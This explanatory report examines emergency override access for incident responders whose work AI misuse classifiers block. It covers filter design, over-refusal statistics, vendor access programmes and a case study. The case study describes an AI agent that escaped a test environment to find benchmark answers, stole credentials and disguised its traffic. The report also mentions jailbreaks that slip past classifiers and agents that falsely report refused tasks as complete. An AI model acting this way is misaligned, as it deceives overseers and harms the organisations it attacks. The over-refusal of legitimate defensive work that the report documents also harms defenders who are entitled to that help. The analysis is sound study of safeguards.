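# Emergency override access for defenders blocked by AI misuse classifiers

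## What is a misuse classifier, and what would an emergency override change?

A misuse classifier is an automated filter that runs alongside an AI model, checks both users' messages and the model's replies, and blocks exchanges it rates as likely to contribute to harm. AI companies use these filters to keep their most capable models from helping with cyberattacks, but the filters also block some defenders. Incident responders, who investigate, contain and repair security breaches, work with attackers' commands and programs, so their questions can look much like an attacker's. One possible remedy is an emergency override, which would let a responder temporarily bypass some of the filters. The responder would get access immediately by stating a need, and someone would review that access afterwards.

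Suppose a freight company finds an intruder on its network late on a Saturday. The responder on duty takes some commands that the intruder left on a server and pastes them into a hosted model, which runs on the developer's machines and is available to customers over the internet. The commands collect password files, switch off the antivirus program and erase part of the server's log. The responder asks what the commands did and in what order, but receives only a notice that a safeguard has stopped the request.

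### What can stop the request

When a request fails, the model itself may have refused it, because developers train models to decline some requests. A classifier block comes from a system separate from the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs such classifiers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect a potentially harmful cyber task during the interaction and stop the model from responding.

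Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a two-stage system. A detector called a probe checks all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Anything the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model trained for the job, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a fast classifier first picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower "safety reasoner" then classifies the response using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

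A responder whose request is blocked may still get an answer. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. But Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may not answer either.

Providers also watch accounts over time. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes human review. It may then block more of their requests, invite them to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban them. A responder who feeds a model pieces of malware all night could plausibly cross such a threshold. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is coarse and may catch valuable defensive work.

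Of these layers, the classifier is the easiest to relax for one customer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos for vetted users. So unblocking a customer can require only a change of configuration. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs showing that an attacker could use a flaw) rose from 2.4% to 92% when the settings for vetted defenders were switched on. Monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous requests stayed on.

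Trained refusals are harder to adjust, though not fixed. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can enable for accounts of users it considers risky. Anthropic warns vetted customers on its help page *Cyber Verification Program* that they may still meet both model refusals and classifier blocks on work their approval covers. An override that lifted only the classifier could therefore leave the responder facing a refusal.

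### Why the text does not settle who is asking

Defenders and attackers can send a model identical requests. Suppose a company discovers that somebody has added an obfuscated script to its login page, scrambled so that a browser can run it but a person can't read it. Decoding such scripts is ordinary defensive work, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes doing it with JavaScript from phishing kits and compromised websites. The responder asks a model to decode the script to find out where the stolen passwords go. The script's author could send the same request, letter for letter, to test how hard the script is to decode, and a second criminal could send it to copy the method.

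This is a dual-use request, meaning the answer can help both an attacker and a defender. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come before either a repair or a break-in.

A responder's explanation of the situation is weak evidence, because anyone can write one. Models have also handled such explanations badly, both refusing legitimate requests and complying with harmful ones. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote two requests that asked for the same actions and differed only in their opening words. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other, so an attacker who learns which opening works can use it.

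Honest users may be refused more often when they explain themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, against 11.6% of the others. People may explain themselves mainly when their requests are sensitive, which could account for the gap, so the researchers also removed the explanations and tried the same tasks again. Refusals fell to 13.7%. These figures come from old models and measure refusals rather than classifier blocks, so they don't show how often classifiers block defenders today. The underlying problem remains, because anyone can type "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and a system that receives only text has little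 evidence that the claim is true.

Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal policy should ignore stated purpose and weigh the technical content. They would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how bad that attack could be, how much expertise it takes, how much a defender would gain, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This seems right when these factors clearly favor answering or refusing. It cannot help with the captured script, because a rule about content must give everyone who sends the script the same answer.

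### Thresholds and false positives

A classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A legitimate request that is blocked or refused is a false positive. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more defenders, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both missed attacks and false positives at once requires a better classifier.

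*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures one such setting. In its method, Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method flags conversations after the answer has gone out, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter that blocks. If a thousand out of a million conversations were harmful, a filter with those rates would catch 780 of them and also block nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocks would affect innocent users. The mistaken blocks would fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

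Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it calls this band of requests the "safety margin". The margin is partly a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches the harmless material in the margin. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate users.

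The US government put export controls on the model on June 12 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests in routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. A provider in this position has strong reasons to fear a missed attack, while others bear most of the harm from a false positive.

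### Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5

After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts activities by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, evading antivirus software, tampering with logs, moving stolen data out | Block | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very high |
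| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic has better controls for admitting known good actors | Security professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | Use leans towards defence; the blocks reduce the number of high-risk requests that get through |
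| Benign use | Incident response, log analysis, malware reverse engineering, applying patches | Allow | Little or no chance of abuse |

By this list, the freight company's responder should get an answer. Incident response and log analysis are benign, and Anthropic says that any block on such work is probably a false positive from the safety margin. But the pasted text records antivirus evasion and log tampering, which are prohibited, and password theft, which counts as high-risk dual use. The classifiers are meant to block all three activities, so they have to distinguish a question about what the commands did from a request for commands that do the same things. Anthropic's pages are not entirely consistent about malware analysis. The list counts malware reverse engineering as benign, but the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* told ordinary users that classifiers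 may interrupt malware analysis.

Some of a responder's work also falls outside the benign category. The responder may need to try an exploit to find out whether the hole the intruder used is still open, and that is high-risk dual use. Even the prohibited list includes techniques that Anthropic says defenders use regularly, such as defense evasion and data exfiltration. Anthropic blocks them anyway because of the harm they can do. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request does not reliably contain that information.

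### The parts of an emergency override

A provider can loosen its filters for everyone, without using any information about who is asking, and Anthropic has done some of this. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic says are as strong as before. Better classifiers can reduce blocking like this without helping attackers, but a policy change applies to attackers too. Fable 5.1, for example, lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

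Standing verified access does use it. The provider checks a customer's identity and line of work in advance, then permanently lifts some blocks, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do through application programmes. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that, of the categories above, a vetted customer can have the high-risk dual-use blocks lifted but not the prohibited ones. This suits people who know in advance that they will need access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its basic tier within two days, which is still slow for a company that applies only after finding an intruder.

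An emergency override puts the access first and most of the checking afterwards. Hospitals, where staff can open restricted patient records in this way, call it "break-glass". Any version for AI models has to settle five things:

- Who may open it. The loosest rule would admit anyone who declares an emergency. A stricter one would admit only people whose identity or employer the provider already knows, which brings the override closer to standing access and leaves out some of the people who need it most.
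- What it unlocks. Decoding a captured script or explaining a log gives an attacker fairly little. Writing a working exploit gives a good deal more. Removing the safety margin and lifting some high-risk dual-use blocks, while keeping the prohibited ones, would be a moderate scope.
- How long it lasts. A period of hours or days that ends by itself limits what a wrongly admitted person can do.
- What the provider logs. The minimum is the account, the stated reason, the prompts and the outputs. This requires data retention, meaning that the provider stores the exchanges. Some customers have arrangements under which it stores nothing, and a reviewer would then have little to read.
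- Who reviews the log, and what happens to somebody who lied. The reviewers could be the provider's staff, the responder's employer or an outside body. If nobody reads the log, the override is just a looser filter with a form in front of it.

The override temporarily gives the person the benefit of the doubt. It does not verify who they are when they ask, or make the classifier more accurate. Expiry and review can stop further misuse, but the provider cannot take back an answer that an attacker has already copied.

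## How often do safeguards block legitimate incident response?

Safeguards do stop real investigations, but the evidence doesn't show how often. The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when hosted models blocked much of the analysis of a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The most detailed count of refusals uses prompts from a student contest and models from 2024. Security researchers have also complained publicly about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has said how often that model's safeguards intervene, but its figure covers all users and doesn't separate mistaken interventions from correct ones.

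### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder was an AI agent, a system in which language models choose and carry out actions without a person directing each step. It escaped from a test environment where OpenAI had reduced safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability. The agent was trying to pass a benchmark called ExploitGym and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

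The agent got in through a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers run the agent's code. It collected credentials, such as keys and access tokens, and used them to reach other systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent's first action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday, July 9. On Saturday night, a single stolen credential gave it administrator rights over several internal server clusters. Its last action came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access.

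By then the agent had taken roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on the Saturday. The responders had to work out what it had done, which credentials it had touched and which activity was a decoy. The agent had hidden its traffic by cutting messages into pieces, scrambling them with a key and compressing them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team recovered once it reproduced the key. The work was far too much to do by hand, so Hugging Face gave it to language models.

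Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the team first used frontier models through commercial APIs, which let programs send requests to a hosted model. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its programs. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's filters. The team used GLM-5.2 to decode the hidden traffic, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials without sending any of the attacker's data outside the company.

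The first disclosure did not name the hosted models, but Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that followed on July 27, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes its statement that they "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's summary of the explanation, the guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, so another company's models may also have blocked requests, but these accounts identify only Anthropic's.

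Hugging Face's wording also doesn't make clear whether the models themselves or the classifiers stopped the work. "Refused" suggests the models and "blocked" suggests classifiers, but Hugging Face may not have intended that distinction. It is therefore unclear whether an override that lifted only the classifiers would have been enough.

If classifiers caused the blocks, many were probably false positives, since Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 treats this kind of work as benign. The blocks also came only about two weeks after Fable 5 returned to service with a new, stricter classifier.

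People drew different conclusions from the case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders in an active incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious files or that get their accounts flagged. Delangue, whose business is built around open models, has long opposed restricting them. In its written disclosure, Hugging Face was more restrained. It called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", said it was passing its experience on to the providers, and advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an incident.

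### How much time the blocks cost

None of these accounts includes a figure for how long the blocks delayed the work. Cisco Talos writes only that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face says its analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. That compares AI with manual analysis, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster a hosted model would have been if it had answered.

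The dates put a rough upper limit on the delay. According to the disclosure, published on a Thursday, the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and already had results from more than 17,000 logged events. The failed attempts, the switch and the main analysis therefore all seem to have happened within about four days. Since the attack ended that Monday, the blocks had little time to prolong the intrusion itself.

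Hugging Face probably lost more time before anyone consulted a model, and an override would not have prevented that delay. According to noze, several of the company's security systems detected signs of the attack, but the company failed to rank the alerts as urgent or connect them while the agent was still active.

The blocks could have done harm in the aftermath. Stolen credentials stay usable until somebody revokes them, and the team needed the decoded traffic to identify them all. A day's delay gives an attacker who has kept copies another day to use them. Hugging Face doesn't report that this happened.

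A block would probably disrupt an ordinary company more than it disrupted Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models during a crisis. The freight company's lone responder, blocked on a Saturday night, might have no second model and would go back to reading the logs by hand.

Even partial blocking can spoil an automated analysis. Hugging Face grouped the agent's actions into about 6,280 clusters. Suppose a pipeline sent each cluster to a model as one request. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 63 clusters would be left unexplained, and a person could read those. If the model blocked a third of the requests, more than 2,000 clusters would be left. A safeguard is also most likely to block requests that contain exploits and payloads, which are often the parts a responder most needs explained.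 Campbell and colleagues also worry that an autonomous defensive agent that meets a refusal may fail silently and report the task as complete.

### Refusals in a student contest

Campbell and colleagues' *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026, is the fullest source of refusal rates. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Because every prompt came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, the paper treats all 291 refusals as mistakes.

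| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| **By model** | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| **By task (five of the eight types)** | |
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| **By wording** | |
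| Contains an attack term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such term | 11.2% |

The zero for log analysis seems inconsistent with the Hugging Face case, which involved large-scale log analysis. The difference is partly due to how the researchers sorted the prompts. They used keyword searches and put each prompt into the first category it matched, checking log analysis last, so a question about malware found in a log would count as malware analysis. The prompts left under log analysis were mostly benign, such as questions about search tools, whereas Hugging Face was submitting logs full of live attack code.

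Wording has a large effect, but it explains few of the refusals. The reported percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the eleven attack terms on the researchers' list, and nearly nine in ten refusals came on prompts with none of them. The researchers also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a program using the prompts' overall meaning correctly picked the refused one about 83% of the time. One using only the attack terms and any claims of authorisation was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models seem to have reacted to the subject as a whole, and a defender can't count on avoiding a refusal by leaving out a few words.

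Prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with an attack term had the highest refusal rate, at 50.0%, compared with 28.7% for prompts that had the term alone. This comparison is weak because, judging from the percentages, only about ten prompts had both features.

The researchers tested for cause and effect by removing the claims and retrying the same tasks, but this test also has a gap. Models often respond differently to the same prompt, so some refused prompts would have succeeded on a second try without any change. The paper reports no rerun of unchanged prompts for comparison. It is still plausible that claims of authorisation backfire, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Attackers use false claims in jailbreaks, and the researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust them.

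The refusal counts are probably too high. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. The list includes "I can't help", which is a reasonable sign of refusal, but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a captured script might well describe it as potentially malicious, so this method could inflate the figure for malware analysis in particular. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had marked 50%. Both shares are far above the overall 12.2%, so the sample must have contained a disproportionate number of refusals, and one can't simply scale the other figures down by the same ratio.

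Some of the refused requests were ambiguous. One student, for example, wanted to train a team with a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose was legitimate, but the program would work just as well for an attacker.

The larger problem for evaluating an override in late 2026 is that the study covers refusals by old models rather than blocks by today's classifiers. Newer models might refuse less, and the classifiers might block more than the models ever refused, so today's block rate could be higher or lower than the study's percentages. The prompts are also single questions from students, whereas a professional investigation may involve hundreds of linked requests and real malware.

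The study also does not show how much the refusals hurt the teams' performance. It describes a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but the results do not include that comparison.

### Reports from practitioners

Cisco Talos calls the friction that guardrails add to legitimate security work the "safety penalty", and argues that only defenders bear it. Attackers can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions or remove the safety training from one that has more. Defenders who rely on a hosted model are bound by the provider's policy and have to work manually each time the model refuses. Talos thinks this trade-off used to be worthwhile because frontier models were well ahead of the alternatives. In its view, the newest frontier models have tighter guardrails and open-weight models have nearly caught up, so defenders now get little extra capability in return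 for the restrictions.

The argument is plausible, but its main evidence is the Hugging Face case. Talos reports no refusal rates of its own and recommends that security teams start measuring theirs, which suggests that many teams don't yet know their rates.

Other complaints concern Fable 5 in the weeks after its June release. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites a researcher at SANS, a security training organisation, whose ordinary defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, kept being switched to the older Opus 4.8. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports that Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch. Suiche suspected that the filter worked by keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, so a simple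 word list is unlikely, but a classifier that reacts strongly to security topics would look much the same to a user.

In a case from outside security, Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session. Even "Hello" could trigger the switch, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Something other than the word itself must have triggered the filter, which may not have been a cyber classifier. Still, the case shows that a fault can affect one account in almost every session while most users notice nothing.

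Some people have adapted by staying on older models. The blog Rentier Digital reports, second-hand, that Suzu Labs researcher Krell keeps using Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' restrictions get in the way of analysing exploits.

These reports show that safeguards block legitimate defensive work, including routine tasks. We can't estimate a rate from them, because people seldom post about requests that went through. The reports are also several months old, and a responder who had trouble in June might have less with a later Fable model.

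The strict safeguards did prevent exploitation in one test. According to Anthropic's results, as reported by Box, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, while Fable 5, which had the stricter safeguards, scored zero.

### What the published rates measure

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Fable 5 falls back to another model in under 5% of sessions. This trigger rate counts every session that triggered the safeguards, whether the request was malicious or harmless. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify refusals, but the company did not immediately respond.

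A false-positive rate would instead be the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards stopped. For an override, the relevant rate covers only legitimate requests from people doing incident response. An average over all users is a poor measure of how often this group is blocked. If one session in a hundred were defensive security work, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall figure could still be well under 5%. Box makes the same objection, noting that security teams are not a representative sample of sessions.

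Counting by session also hides differences in length. A session might be one question or a whole night of work, and a long one gives the filter many chances to make a mistake. If each request in an investigation had an independent 2% chance of a false block, the probability of at least one block over 100 requests would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A filter that passes 98% of such requests could therefore still interrupt most investigations of that length. The harm depends on which request is blocked and how the fallback model handles it. A block does little harm if Opus 4.8 gives a decent answer instead, but one that stops the decoding of a stolen-password script may hold up everything after it.

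The reductions announced for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are good news for defenders, but they are relative to an earlier model. They don't show how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes, or how the reduction is split between ordinary programmers and people handling malware. Zhang and colleagues chose their 1% false-positive rate as a setting for their test, so it doesn't measure current blocking either.

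None of these figures covers blocks during live incidents. Measuring those would require counting the investigations in which responders turned to a hosted model and the requests that failed, then recording why each request failed and how long it took to get an answer another way. No single party has all of this information. A provider can count its blocks but often can't tell whether the user is responding to an emergency, and that same uncertainty causes the false positives. The responder knows, but may be bound by a confidentiality agreement and has little reason to keep statistics during an incident. Hugging Face was unusual in publishing its experience, but it described the share of refused work only as "a large part".

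## What can a blocked responder do today?

As of December 2026, a responder whose company enrolled with an AI provider before the breach can get past many blocks, but one who applies after finding the intruder will probably wait days. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified users standing access, and both list incident response as an approved use. Neither company publishes a faster or round-the-clock route for a live incident. For the first night or two, an unenrolled company has to rely on products or outside firms that already have access, use an open-weight model, or read the logs by hand.

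### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". That description is more sweeping than its policy for Fable 5, under which the classifiers should allow incident response. Any customer can still get help with reviewing code, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts. For much other security work, Anthropic expects security staff to apply to its verification programme, which it split into three tiers in October.

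| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, security operations, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
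| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A responder needs Defense Access, which relaxes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 models. With it, the freight company's responder should be able to get a model to explain the intruder's commands. Checking whether the intruder's way in still works is closer to the limit, because Defense Access includes validating vulnerabilities but leaves exploit development to Red Team Access. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference, but few investigations need any of those. Mistaken blocks, which can continue after approval, are likely to be a bigger nuisance than these prohibitions.

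A company applies once, through an owner or administrator of its Claude account, so the responder on duty may have to wake one of them. The applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, gives the company's legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. The company must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require a phishing-resistant form of multi-factor authentication and stop accepting long-lived API keys. These conditions are sensible because an attacker would gain a lot from stealing an account with relaxed safeguards. But a company that doesn't meet them would have to change how its staff log in while an intruder is on its network.

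The two-day target is recent. In an October version of the same help page, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days. Anthropic doesn't guarantee an answer within two days, and it mentions no faster queue for a company with an active intruder. Applicants can't edit a submitted application, and a rejected company must wait seven days to reapply, so a mistake in the application could delay access by a week. Anthropic may reject a company because it can't confirm the company's identity, or because it sees a risk that somebody could force the company to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

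After approval, access switches on automatically for individual and Team plans, but an administrator has to assign it on Enterprise plans and for API customers. Customers who buy Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry still have to apply to Anthropic, and they wait about five business days after approval for the Mythos models.

Anthropic also requires data retention from organisations in the programme so that it can watch for misuse, except that those already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. For others, Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but this isn't generally available yet. A company with strict rules on customer data may therefore need a lawyer's approval before a responder can use the access, and that is also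 hard to get outside working hours.

Firms that investigate breaches for clients need a second approval. Membership covers only a company's own code, products and infrastructure, so Defense Access alone would not let a firm use the model on the freight company's logs. The firm has to register its work as a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed results. A firm can apply only once it is in the programme, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, so starting from nothing would take about nine days. A firm that serves clients without the approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access.

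### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. It expanded the pilot in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

By May the programme had a standard level and two relaxed ones. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not try it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for attacking the live site. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more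 permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Because this change came from training a separate model, an override that switched off a classifier would not reproduce it.

OpenAI has since made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the addition of two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers malware analysis, incident response and most other defensive work, and individuals can apply for it as well as companies and governments. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it. The tiers unlock different models:

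| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
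| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The tier meant for incident response leaves OpenAI's newest models under the same safeguards as everyone else's. A Blue customer who wants fewer refusals generally has to use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or an older model. Anthropic's Defense Access includes its Mythos models, so it looks like the better offer for a responder. Whether it is better in practice depends on how often each company's relaxed filters still interrupt real investigations, and there are no public figures on that.

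To join Daybreak, a company fills in an intake form and completes a business check with Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible. Buying a contract from OpenAI doesn't guarantee access, and *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives no target time for the decision. After approval, an administrator has to switch Daybreak on for the right people or API projects, and the change takes effect in 10 to 15 minutes.

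An individual may not be able to start the process at night. Before checking an applicant's identity, OpenAI requires a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is logging in). A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Company-managed accounts can't use Advanced Account Security, so an employee would have to apply with a personal account and then decide whether to put data stolen from the employer into it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

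In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block even approved users from credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold on a system), malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Logs of an intrusion may record most of these activities, so the safeguards could mistakenly block an approved responder. Users can report a mistaken block to support, but OpenAI warns that support staff can't grant access or overturn a failed verification.

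Users can also lose standing access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI recently found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue users and asked them to reapply. Any company that relies on this kind of access should send a test request from time to time, so that it doesn't first discover a problem during a breach.

### What responders could get in July

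In July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered responders a verified way past the filters, despite what Hugging Face's experience might suggest. Under OpenAI's May terms, approved defenders already faced fewer classifier blocks when analysing malware or working out what a compiled program does. Before the October relaunch, Anthropic described its programme as free, application-based and available for its Opus and Sonnet models.

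Both offers had gaps. Anthropic's programme did not yet cover Fable 5, one of the two models that Hugging Face named, although approval might have helped with Opus. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page listed malware analysis among the approved uses but not incident response. Companies that had enrolled in the spring had verified access, at least on some models, but both offers required an application first, which left out any company that first needed access during an attack. The October changes broadened the approved access and shortened the target wait, but companies still had to be approved before they got access.

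In its account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that it had since brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. By the time the two companies' teams made contact, Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models. OpenAI had an unusual reason to help, since its own models had carried out the attack.

After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI made a similar offer to the affected states and utilities, which included up to $1 million in API credits, Daybreak access and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). These cases suggest that a provider can make special arrangements for a victim when it wants to. But OpenAI doesn't say how quickly the utilities got access, and a freight company with no contact at OpenAI could hardly count on the same treatment.

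In October, Anthropic (2026) started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It could be very useful to participants, but Anthropic presents it as part of a long-term effort to secure these systems, not as an emergency line.

### Access through a product or an outside firm

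A company can sometimes benefit from a provider's relaxed safeguards without applying for them, because its security vendor has already applied. OpenAI lists more than 35 partner products and services that use its Daybreak models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* includes a CrowdStrike tool that assesses risks in cloud systems and a Darktrace tool that adds business context to incidents. In August, Anthropic also began working with partners to put Mythos 5 into their products.

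Customers of such a product usually can't send the model arbitrary requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. A product that returns only a patch or an alert gives an attacker much less to work with. Such products are a good way to reach many defenders safely, but they help only with the tasks the vendor planned for. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's own code and suggest fixes. It might find the flaw that let the intruder in, but it won't decode a captured script or analyze a night's server logs.

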